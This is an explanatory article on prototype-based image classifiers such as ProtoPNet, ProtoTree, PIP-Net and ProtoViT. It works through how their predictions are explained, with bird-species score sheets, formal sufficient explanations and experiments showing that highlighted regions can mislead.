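# Local and global analysis of learned prototypes: explaining one prediction and auditing everything a model has learned

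## Prototype networks and the two questions asked of them

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are examples, or parts of examples, kept from the training data. For instance, if the head of a bird in a photograph closely resembles the head of a clay-colored sparrow in the training set, the model adds points to that species' score. It then chooses the class with the highest score. Because the model calculates its answer from these comparisons, a person can read them as the explanation for that answer.

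Researchers examine these models in two ways. A local analysis shows which prototypes an input matched and how those matches added up to one prediction. A global analysis shows all the prototypes and their links to classes, so that a person can see what the model has learned and whether any prototypes are duplicates or have no clear meaning.

Most methods for explaining neural networks fit an explanation to an ordinary network after it has been trained. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the explanation into the network instead. Their model, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), is the starting point for most of the later work. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, found 1,395 papers that cite it and surveyed 53 from leading venues, 42 of them on images. In medical imaging alone, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype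 Learning*, count 486 studies that use prototypes of some kind, though in many of them the prototypes are never displayed. Of the 101 studies they examined closely, 26 offer explanations through parts or cases, and only four test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

### From a photograph to a class total

Prototype networks are usually tested on CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, many of which differ only in small details. Each photograph comes with a species label, a box around the bird, and the locations of 15 body parts, such as the beak, nape and left wing. *Evaluation and Improvement* (2023) lists all 15. ProtoPNet learns from the species labels alone, although Chen and colleagues use the boxes to crop the training photographs. Because they don't use the part locations in training, researchers can use them later to check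 what a prototype represents.

A cropped photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, first passes through the convolutional layers of a standard image-recognition network and two small extra layers. These layers output a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a latent patch, a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one location in the image, roughly a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers pick the vector's length by cross-validation.

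Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues give every species ten of them, so the whole model has 2,000. These are prototypical parts: each one stands for a region such as a head or a wing bar, and not for a whole bird. The network compares every prototype with every latent patch, which makes 98,000 comparisons for a single photograph. (*Similarity or distance?*, a question on the PyTorch programming forum that quotes the official code, shows arrays of just these sizes, with patches of 128 numbers.)

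Each comparison begins with the squared distance d² between the two vectors, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The network then converts distance into similarity with the formula

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. At a distance of zero the similarity reaches its ceiling, log(1/ε). As the distance grows the fraction approaches 1, and the similarity falls towards zero.

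Each prototype gets a 7 by 7 grid of similarities, called the activation map, which software can enlarge to the size of the photograph and draw as a heat map. The network keeps only the largest value in the grid as the prototype's similarity score, which measures how strongly the part is present at the best-matching location in the image.

Chen and colleagues give two scores for a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. A prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scores 3.954, and a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, scores 1.447. Solving the formula for distance gives d² = (1 − ε·eˢ) / (eˢ − 1), where s is the score. For any ε up to 0.0001, the two squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. The extra layers end in a function that keeps every number in a latent patch between 0 and 1, so the squared distance between two patches of 128 numbers can be at most 128.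 Both heads are close matches compared with that maximum, though the squared distance for the Brewer's sparrow is about sixteen times as large.

The logarithm reduces that factor of sixteen to a factor of less than three between the scores. It also makes the scale uneven. A squared distance of 10 gives a score of about 0.1 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, so poor matches are hard to tell apart by score. Among close matches, each tenfold decrease in squared distance adds about 2.3 to the score, until the squared distance nears ε.

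The last step is a weighted sum. Each prototype has a class weight for every class. To get a class's total, the network multiplies each of the 2,000 similarity scores by the prototype's weight for that class and adds up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest total, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities.

Later models keep this sequence of steps but change how individual steps work. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, describe the common design as a feature extractor, a similarity layer and a decision layer. The decision layer can be a weighted sum or, in ProtoTree, a decision tree. The similarity formula also varies, enough that *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) sets out to extend one explanation method to the different versions. Moffett, Willard and colleagues,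 in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, report that replacing distance with a measure based on the angle between the vectors makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. Because the formulas differ, scores from different models are not comparable. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), a successor whose prototypes consist of several movable parts, uses the cosine of the angle, which cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.960 is a very strong match. Under the original formula, 0.960 would mean a squared distance of about 0.6, twice that of the wrong sparrow.

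The loss in accuracy is modest. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The prototype versions scored between 76.1% and 80.2% on cropped CUB photographs. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and prototypes improved accuracy on two older networks. Adding up the totals of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left a person with more prototypes to look through.

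### How training turns vectors into pictures

Training has three stages, which can repeat.

**Shaping the latent space.** The prototypes start as arbitrary vectors. Chen and colleagues fix the weight between a prototype and its own class at 1, and between a prototype and every other class at −0.5. They then train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to minimise the sum of three terms. The cross-entropy term penalises wrong predictions. The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. Lowering it pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its class. The separation cost pushes each image's patches away from the prototypes of all other classes. If a patch of a warbler photograph lies close to a sparrow prototype, the separation cost rises, and the −0.5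 weight lowers the warbler score. The prototypes therefore move towards features that mark one class and are absent from the rest.

These costs do not push apart the ten prototypes of one species, so several of them can represent the same feature. The cluster cost only requires each image to be near at least one prototype, and the separation cost acts only between species.

**Projection.** After this stage a prototype is still only a point in the latent space, with no image attached. An earlier prototype network trained a second network, a decoder, to draw an image from each vector, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images on natural photographs. Projection instead finds the latent patch nearest to each prototype among all training images of the same class, and overwrites the prototype with it. The prototype is then identical to the vector that the network computes at a known location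 in a known photograph, so the photograph can represent it. In *ProtoPNet*, the code package that accompanies the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues search only the original photographs, not the rotated and skewed copies that they add for training.

To crop the photograph, the program enlarges the prototype's activation map to the size of the image and takes the smallest rectangle containing the pixels with the top 5% of values. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2,500 pixels, so the crop has at least the area of a square about 50 pixels on a side, even if the relevant feature is a thin stripe or an eye.

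Projection moves the prototypes, which changes every score that depends on them and could in principle make the classifier much less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a short way compared with their distances to an image's patches, the total of the correct class falls by at most m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. The total of any wrong class rises by at most the same amount, so a correct prediction stays correct if its lead is at least twice this bound. The guarantee is rather loose because the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem covers only predictions with a lead of about 14 points or more. The proof also assumes that the weights from prototypes to other classes are zero, but they are −0.5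 at the first projection.

Projection guarantees where the picture comes from. Whether viewers interpret the picture correctly depends on two further assumptions, which Xu-Darme and colleagues spell out. The first is that vectors close together in the latent space belong to image regions that look alike, which training encourages only indirectly, through labels. The second is that each vector corresponds to one limited region of the photograph, and this rests on the layout of the convolutional network.

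**Fitting the class weights.** With the network and prototypes frozen, the program adjusts the class weights to reduce both classification errors and a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty pushes those weights from their starting value of −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want this because negative weights let the model argue by exclusion (the bird is a sparrow because it does not look like a warbler), and they would like it to do so less. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's weights as constrained to be positive, but the original training procedure has no such constraint, so anyone tracing a prediction through the model should expect some small negative terms.

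### One table, read in two directions

Local analysis starts from one image and finds the prototypes nearest to it. Global analysis starts from a prototype and finds the images, or patches of images, nearest to it. *Deformable ProtoPNet* defines the two terms this way, and the original code package has a program for each, `local_analysis.py` and `global_analysis.py`. In a table of similarity scores with a row for every image in a dataset and a column for every prototype, local analysis reads along a row and global analysis reads down a column. To explain a prediction, a local analysis must also use the class weights. To describe a model, a global analysis must cover all the prototypes and the classes they contribute to.

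Different people need the two readings. A user with one case, such as a birdwatcher with a photograph or a radiologist with a scan, needs the row to decide whether to believe the model's answer, and can start with the ten prototypes of the predicted class. A developer who is about to release the model, or an auditor who has to approve it, has no particular image in mind and wants to know what all 2,000 prototypes respond to, which may include twigs or sky. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species usually stands for background, and a user who looks at one bird can't see this.

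In one of their examples, a photograph of a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypes all come from the correct species and all match the wing. This is reassuring as an explanation of the prediction, but the user cannot tell from this row whether the model has learned three different things about the jay's wing or stored the same thing three times. To find out, someone has to look at the columns and see what else each of the three prototypes matches.

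Some papers in this literature use "local" and "global" to describe how much of an image one prototype covers. This is easy to confuse with local and global analysis, where the words describe how much of the model a person is examining. *ProtoPFormer* (2022), a prototype model built on a vision transformer (a newer type of image network), has a "global branch", whose prototypes the model compares with a summary of the entire image, and a "local branch", whose prototypes represent individual parts. *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) has local prototypes for boundaries and textures and global prototypes for an object's overall shape. Le and colleagues call a prototype "global" if it encodes a whole scan and "region" if it encodes a part, and they class ProtoPNet under "region". Although all of a ProtoPNet's prototypes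 represent parts, a person can analyze the model both locally and globally.

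## Explaining one prediction through its matched prototypes

By the time a ProtoPNet has made a prediction, it has computed everything that a local analysis needs. What remains is to choose some of the 2,000 similarity scores and draw them. The procedure of Chen and colleagues comes down to six steps:

1. Compute the similarity score of every prototype for the photograph.
2. Rank the prototypes by score, either across the whole model or within one species.
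3. Take the prototypes near the top, enlarge the 7 by 7 activation map of each to the size of the photograph, and lay it over the photograph as a heat map.
4. Draw a box around the region above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, by the same rule that crops a prototype's source patch.
5. Put the boxed photograph beside the source patch.
6. Multiply the similarity score by the class weight, and list the result as the prototype's points towards the class total.

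Chen and colleagues' program for explaining a single prediction also takes the photograph's correct class as input, so it suits a researcher with labelled images better than a birdwatcher who wants to know the species.

The cut-off in step 4 is relative to each map, so every prototype gets a box, even one that matches nothing in the photograph well. The box covers at least about 2,500 pixels, although the similarity score comes from a single grid cell of about 1,000 pixels. If two separate regions both match well, the box covers both and the area between them.

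*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) compares boxes with similarity heat maps as explanations. It uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time. One FunnyBirds test, single deletion, compares the importance an explanation gives each part with the change in the model's output when that part is removed. A ProtoPNet scored 0.24 with boxes and 0.73 with heat maps. The difference comes from the display, so the heat map is the more trustworthy explanation when a reader has both.

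### A score sheet for a woodpecker

Chen and colleagues explain a model's prediction for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They print the three strongest prototype matches for the correct species and the three strongest for a competitor, the red-cockaded woodpecker. In the table below, the row for all other prototypes of each species is that species' total minus the printed points.

| Species | Match | Similarity score | Class weight | Points |
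|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third match | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-bellied | All other prototypes | | | 15.807 |
| **Red-bellied** | **Total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First match | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second match | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third match | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
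| Red-cockaded | All other prototypes | | | 9.924 |
| **Red-cockaded** | **Total** | | | **16.886** |

The class weights are all so close to their starting value of 1 that the points mostly follow the similarity scores.

The red-bellied woodpecker's total is 15.850 points higher than its competitor's. Under softmax, the difference between two totals is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so this lead makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable. The three rows printed for each species account for 9.967 points of the lead. The other 5.883 points come from rows that the figure omits, and those rows alone would favour the correct species by about 360 to 1.

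Those missing rows supply 48% of the winner's total. Most of these points must come from its seven other prototypes, since training pushes the weights from other species' prototypes towards zero. That works out at about 2.3 points each, a little less than the red-cockaded woodpecker gets from its best match. The printed explanation, that the head and wing look right, is therefore true but incomplete, because about half the score comes from middling resemblances that the figure doesn't show.

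The competitor's sheet also helps a viewer interpret the totals. The correct woodpecker gets 32.736 points, and the wrong one gets 16.886, which might seem surprisingly high. In the sparrow example from Chen and colleagues, the correct species gets 27.895 points, while an albatross, an indigo bunting, a cardinal and a common yellowthroat each get between 4.7 and 5.7. If the two examples are comparable, the baseline for an unrelated bird is about 5 points, and 16.886 is the score of a near relative.

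### Which matches to show

An explanation that fits on a page leaves out most of the 2,000 terms in a class total, so the designer has to choose which ones to show.

One option is to show the few prototypes with the highest similarity scores, whatever their species. For a photograph of a cardinal, Chen and colleagues find that the three nearest prototypes are all cardinal heads. This view is useful because it would reveal a strong match with the wrong species. But it leaves out the class weights, and it tends to be repetitive because a ProtoPNet's strongest matches often fall on overlapping regions of the bird. A viewer could conclude that the model used only the cardinal's head, when the other seven cardinal prototypes may have contributed a good part of the cardinal score.

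Showing all ten prototypes of the predicted species includes the weak matches, which can be informative. If the wing prototypes of a species score low on a photograph, the wing may be out of view or may look wrong for that species. But this view leaves out the other species, whose prototypes also match to some degree. A viewer who sees ten rows of evidence for a red-bellied woodpecker can't tell whether another species had nearly as much.

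Published figures often show only some of the prototypes that contribute to a prediction. For each example, the supplement to *Deformable ProtoPNet* shows only the two best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, "for simplicity", although the model has six per class. One photograph of an eastern towhee gets a class total of 6.945, and its best-matching prototype has a similarity of 0.960. The two prototypes shown would need class weights of about 3.6 to reach that total alone, and those weights start at 1. Much of the total therefore probably comes from the four omitted prototypes.

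The third option is to list every prototype with a non-zero contribution. ProtoPNet's similarity formula never gives exactly zero, so its list would include every prototype whose class weight isn't exactly zero. Small contributions can also add up. If the 1,990 prototypes of other species had an average score of 1 and an average weight of −0.001, they would take about 2 points off the total, nearly as much as the red-cockaded woodpecker's best match adds. A figure with three or even ten rows would not show this.

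For the woodpecker, the explanation could be "its head and wing match", "its head and wing match and seven other prototypes match moderately", or "it matches twice as well as the next candidate". All three are accurate, but the last comes closest to explaining why the model chose this species over another, and it requires the sheets of at least two classes. A few matching rows still don't guarantee the prediction, because rows outside the figure could change which class scores highest.

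### ProtoTree: a path of yes-or-no tests

One way out of this difficulty is to build a model whose predictions depend on only a few prototypes. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replace the weighted sum with a binary tree that has one prototype at each fork. The network finds the latent patch nearest to that prototype and converts the distance d between them (not squared this time) into the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

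p(right) = exp(−d), and p(left) = 1 − exp(−d)

A perfect match gives a probability of 1, so going right means the part is present and going left means it is absent. The two branches are equally likely at a distance of about 0.69.

During training, an image takes both branches at every fork, weighted by these probabilities. It reaches every leaf with a weight equal to the product of the probabilities along the path. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the weighted average over all the leaves. The tree can then be trained by the usual methods, but the explanation would be no shorter than a sum over prototypes, because every prototype still contributes.

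After training, the tree can predict with a single path instead of averaging over all its leaves. It can pick the leaf with the greatest weight or, at each fork, go right if the probability of doing so exceeds 0.5 and left otherwise. On CUB, Nauta and her co-authors find that the first rule agrees with the full average on 99.9% of test images and the second on 98.7%. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 82.20% with the full average to 82.19% with the first rule and 82.07% with the second. The average path has 8.3 forks, the shortest three and the longest nine. When the tree predicts with a single path, those forks are the whole computation after feature extraction, so the figure can show every step.

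One such path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest (present), a black wing (present) and a black stripe near the eye (absent). The tree shows the missing stripe as a step in the decision, so the viewer can check it. A ProtoPNet score sheet doesn't display this kind of test, because a prototype that fails to match adds few points and drops out of the list of top matches.

A path through the tree also makes bad reasons easier to notice. For a white-breasted nuthatch, the matching prototypes are a dark tail, a contrasting eye, sky, a white chest and a blue-grey wing. In a model that sums prototype scores, the sky might be one small term among 2,000, but here it is a step on the path to the prediction. Another fork separates the gray catbird from the black tern by whether the image contains a green leaf, since the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them.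 When the tree misclassifies a bird, a developer can follow the path back to the fork where it took the wrong branch.

Yes-or-no answers don't show how close each test was. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both send the image to the right. If an image passes eight forks with a probability of 0.95 at each, its leaf has a weight of about 0.66 in the full average. With 0.6 at each fork, the weight is about 0.02, but the two paths look identical unless the figure also prints the probabilities.

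A "no" is also harder to verify than a "yes", because there is no matching location in the photograph to check. The species may lack the stripe, the bird may have turned its head, or a twig may cover the eye, and the tree treats all these cases alike. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root are sometimes less meaningful than those near the leaves, probably because a single patch has to divide so many species into two groups.

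### PIP-Net: positive evidence and abstention

*PIP-Net* (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network), by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, returns to the score sheet but makes it much shorter. Each prototype is one output channel of the network rather than a stored vector, and its pictures are the image patches on which that channel responds most strongly.

The network divides the image into a finer grid than ProtoPNet's, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells depending on the underlying network. In each cell, a softmax function distributes a total of 1 among all the prototypes, and training pushes the network to give nearly all of it to one of them. A prototype's highest value in the grid is its presence score, which is between 0 and 1 and serves as the similarity score. For six prototypes, an image might have the presence scores 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, which a person can read as meaning that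 the first, fifth and sixth prototypes are present.

A class total is again the sum of scores times class weights, but no weight can be negative, and more than 99% of them are zero. Suppose one class has a weight of 4 for the first prototype and 2 for the fifth, and another class has a weight of 3 for the sixth. With the presence scores above, the totals are 5.2 and 3.0. Neither class loses points when the other is present, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog can give high totals to both breeds.

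The choice of which matches to show matters less here because a figure can show all of them. A typical bird photograph has about ten prototypes with presence scores above 0.1 that are relevant to at least one class, and about four of these are relevant to the predicted class.

The class totals start at zero and only go up, so when an image contains nothing the model has learned to recognise, they all stay near zero and PIP-Net can abstain. An ordinary classifier that reports only softmax probabilities can't abstain this way, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. Nauta and her co-authors give the example of three classes with totals of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21. There is hardly any evidence for any of these classes, but softmax gives them probabilities of 26%, 45% and 29%. PIP-Net applies softmax to the class totals during training but not when making predictions.

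In practice someone has to decide how low is too low. The researchers set a threshold for each class so that 95% of images from the model's own dataset passed, which means that the model would wrongly reject the other 5%. They then tried photographs from other datasets:

| Model trained on | Accepted pet photographs | Accepted bird photographs | Accepted car photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | | 12.9% | 0.9% |
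| Birds (CUB) | 8.1% | | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | |

The cat-and-dog model rejects nearly every car but accepts about one bird in eight. Abstention is therefore more useful against images that are plainly out of place than against other animals.

PIP-Net can use the absence of a feature as evidence, but it can't show this in its explanations. Suppose two species have white chests and one also has an eye stripe. The white chest adds 5 points to the plain species' score and 4 to the striped species' score, and the stripe adds 3 to the striped species' score. A bird with a stripe scores 5 as the plain species and 7 as the striped one. Without the stripe, it scores 5 and 4, so the model predicts the plain species. The explanation for that prediction lists only the white chest, which both species share. The missing stripe decided the prediction, but its effect is built into the difference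 between the two species' weights for the white chest, whereas a ProtoTree would show it as a fork in the tree.

PIP-Net also ignores how many times a part appears. It keeps only the highest value for each prototype, so one wheel and four wheels give the same presence score. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not suit datasets where two classes differ only in the number of parts.

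### More pictures for each match

Later models have mostly kept the score sheet but changed how they illustrate each prototype. One reason is that a single source patch doesn't show which of its features the prototype represents, so viewers have to guess. In a ProtoPNet explanation for a male ruby-throated hummingbird, the prototype's patch contains the red throat, and most people would assume that the model has recognised it. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, a model that illustrates each prototype with several training patches that fall inside a ball around it in the latent space. For the hummingbird, the extra patches suggest that the prototype may represent more than the red throat.

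ProtoConcepts also shares prototypes between species, so the evidence for a Baltimore oriole can include patches from photographs of other birds. The arithmetic on the sheet stays the same, but a viewer can no longer assume that every picture in the predicted species' column shows that species, and has to look for what the patches have in common.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, make the pictures that explain a prediction more precise. Their model, ProtoViT, uses a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. A prototype consists of up to four such vectors. To match it with a photograph, the model finds the prototype vector and image square that are most similar, sets both aside, and repeats the search among the squares next to the one it just matched.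 The matched squares can therefore follow the shape of a curved neck or a folded wing.

The similarity score is the sum of the cosine similarities, rescaled so that prototypes with fewer vectors can reach the same maximum. If a prototype has kept two of its four vectors and they have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, its score is (4 / 2) × 1.7 = 3.4 out of a possible 4. Each vector belongs to a specific square, so the program can outline the matching squares without enlarging a coarse map or choosing a percentile.

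Ma and co-authors show the score sheet for a barn swallow beside the one for the tree swallow, the model's second choice, so the viewer can compare the two. Another figure shows the nearest prototypes for several test images, following the local analysis of Chen and colleagues. One match pairs a white-breasted kingfisher's blue tail with the blue tail in the prototype.

The outlines show exactly which squares the model matched, but they show less precisely which pixels influenced the match, because a transformer mixes information from the whole image into each square's vector. Ma and colleagues point out that deep convolutional networks have the same problem, since their later layers can also draw on most of the image.

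## Two ways an explanation of one prediction can mislead

A score sheet can mislead a reader about a prediction even when every number on it is correct. Prototypes left out of the figure could have reversed the prediction, so a reader who sees only the matches in the figure may wrongly think that they determine the class. The similarity score also depends on pixels outside the box, though the reader may think that the pixels inside it produced the score.

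### Matches that do not settle the class

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the same explanation accompanies opposite answers. A classifier tells emperor penguins from royal penguins by dividing a photograph into a 2 by 2 grid of latent patches and comparing these with five prototypes. The table names the prototypes only to help the reader, since a real network would not produce names.

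| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, case A | Score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor total** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal total** | | | **115** | **115** |

In case A the emperor total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal total is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115. The model predicts a royal penguin, and a figure with room for one match shows the royal beak with its score of 8. In case B the two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, which raises the emperor total to 137. The royal total stays at 115, so the model predicts an emperor penguin. The strongest match is still the royal beak, with its score of 8.

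Soria and colleagues propose a stricter kind of explanation that rules this out. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent patches, such as their similarity to certain prototypes, that is sufficient for the prediction. The model must assign the same class to every image for which those facts hold. The complete table of similarity scores is always sufficient, so the task is to find a small set that is also sufficient.

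Their simplest algorithm works down the list of prototypes from the highest score:

1. Add the next prototype to the explanation and fix its score at the observed value.
2. Let every prototype outside the explanation take any score between zero and the lowest score inside it.
3. For each rival class, pick the allowed scores that help it most. A prototype gets the maximum if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and zero otherwise.
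4. Stop if the predicted class holds its lead over every rival even then. If not, go back to step 1.

For the penguin in case A, the algorithm begins with the royal beak at 8, so the other four scores can be anything from 0 to 8. The worst case puts both emperor prototypes and the black back at 8 and the royal crests at 0. The emperor total is then 216 and the royal total 120, so the royal beak alone is not enough. The algorithm next adds the emperor's neck patch at 3, which limits the remaining three scores to at most 3. The worst case now gives the emperor 81 and the royal penguin 95, so the algorithm stops.

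The finished explanation is that the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3, and nothing else scores more than 3. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its modest score is an upper limit on all the remaining scores, which rules out case B. An ordinary figure with the same two pictures would look odd, and a viewer might well mistake the neck patch for a reason to predict a royal penguin.

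### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class, and ran the algorithm on the predictions. The table gives the average number of prototypes in an explanation.

| Dataset | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
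| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The usual explanation shows about ten prototypes. The guarantee requires an average of 239 for birds, or 12% of the model's prototypes, and about 90% for CIFAR-100. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. That is probably fair for birds, but averages can't establish it for every dataset. Correct predictions on cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, but a few long explanations could raise the average that high even if most cars needed fewer than ten.

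Wrong predictions need longer explanations than correct ones on every dataset where the two can be compared. This is probably because the predicted class tends to lead by less when the model is wrong, so the algorithm needs more prototypes to rule out every other class. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty. An explanation with 352 prototypes is too long to read, but its length could warn a birdwatcher that the prediction may be wrong.

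In August 2026 Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to models with other similarity formulas. On CUB the same algorithm gave these results (the ± figures show the spread between images):

| Model | Main difference from ProtoPNet | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Each prototype has a spread as well as a centre | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
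| ProtoPool | Classes share a pool of prototypes | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | Compares the angles between vectors | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | Few class weights, none of them negative | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

The newly trained ProtoPNet needs 314 prototypes, while the earlier one needed 239, so the count depends a lot on the particular model. For three of the models, the spread is more than twice the average, which means a few images with very long explanations pull the average up. A typical PIP-Net explanation for a bird may therefore be short enough to print.

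A guarantee is easier to reach with PIP-Net because it has so few class weights that prototypes outside the explanation can add little to a rival class's score. On Oxford Pets, though, the algorithm needs more prototypes for PIP-Net (131) than for ProtoPNet (99). A second algorithm, which starts with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, reduces PIP-Net's number to 30.

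### How much of the size comes from strictness

The guarantee covers every combination of scores within the allowed ranges, including many that no photograph could produce. Suppose that 900 of the 2,000 bird prototypes have class weights that are 0.01 higher for a rival than for the predicted species, and that the lowest score in the explanation is 2. The worst case gives all 900 prototypes a score of 2, which moves the rival 18 points closer, more than the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 15.850 points. But a photograph would have to match all 900 prototypes equally well, though most are of unrelated species, and match none that count the other way.

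Some combinations are geometrically impossible. If a latent patch is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. Soria and colleagues used this rule, the triangle inequality, to narrow the range of possible scores for prototypes outside the explanation. The resulting explanations list pairs of one latent patch and one prototype. To compare the two methods, the researchers multiplied the size of the simpler explanations by 49, the number of latent patches in a photograph.

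For correct predictions on CUB, the geometric method needs 671 pairs and the simpler method needs 10,632. Counted in pairs, most of the simpler method's explanation therefore came from combinations that cannot occur, although part of the reduction may be due to a final pass in which the geometric method drops unnecessary pairs. The researchers ran this version on only five images per species. For wrong predictions, the geometric limits did not shorten the explanation, which had to include all 98,000 pairs.

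Even 671 pairs amount to about 14 distances for each latent patch, which is far too many to read. The geometric rule also excludes only impossible combinations, not unnatural ones, so the published sizes are upper limits on the number of pairs needed to determine a real photograph's class. The true number could be much lower. One could find out directly by searching a large collection for photographs that share their ten strongest matches, with nearly the same scores, but get different classes. The penguins in cases A and B are invented, so they prove that such pairs can exist but don't show how common they are.

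An engineer who must certify a model against manipulated images needs the strict guarantee, but a birdwatcher with an ordinary photograph can usually do without it.

### Why a highlighted region can be in the wrong place

Each latent patch in a ProtoPNet depends on its receptive field, which is the set of all pixels that can affect it. The receptive field grows with every convolutional layer because each layer combines neighbouring cells. When software enlarges the activation map, it draws each cell's score over only the square in the corresponding position, which can mislead readers about which pixels produced the score.

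In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated that the average receptive field of a latent patch is 100% of the image in most of the standard networks on which researchers have built prototype models. The smallest average, in VGG19, is about 70%. Pixels in the bottom right corner of the photograph can therefore affect the score of a cell in the top left corner of the map.

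Carmichael and colleagues point out that the link between a cell's position and a place in the photograph is easy to break. If a ProtoPNet had one extra step that swapped the rows and columns of the grid, each prototype's highest score and every prediction would stay the same, but the heat maps would highlight the wrong places. Enlarging the map also turns 49 numbers into a smooth image of 50,176 pixels, which looks far more precise than the calculation behind it.

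The receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a score, but most of those pixels may have very little effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether the usual box is badly wrong.

### Experiments on the highlighted region

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) took a photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would make the prototype match the stomach instead. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and the model still had to predict the right species. To measure how often this works, they tested the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They counted a success if at least one of the five came to match a different location better than the original.

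The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for a ProtoPNet built on the network ResNet-18, and on 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34. Training the models on photographs with similar noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 model and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34 model, a loss few users would accept.

The experiment shows that two regions can be nearly identical to the model and look nothing alike to a person, which Hoffmann and colleagues call the semantic gap. It provides little evidence of how often matches go wrong in ordinary photographs, because someone has to design the noise. It also does not show that the box was in the wrong place to begin with, because the researchers altered the regions they wanted the model to compare.

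In their other experiment, which involves no attacker, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species with JPEG at a low quality setting. The loss of quality is hard to see. With ResNet-18, the model classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, and 44.8% when none were. On the uncompressed photographs, scores for the strongest prototypes dropped sharply, and different prototypes scored highest.

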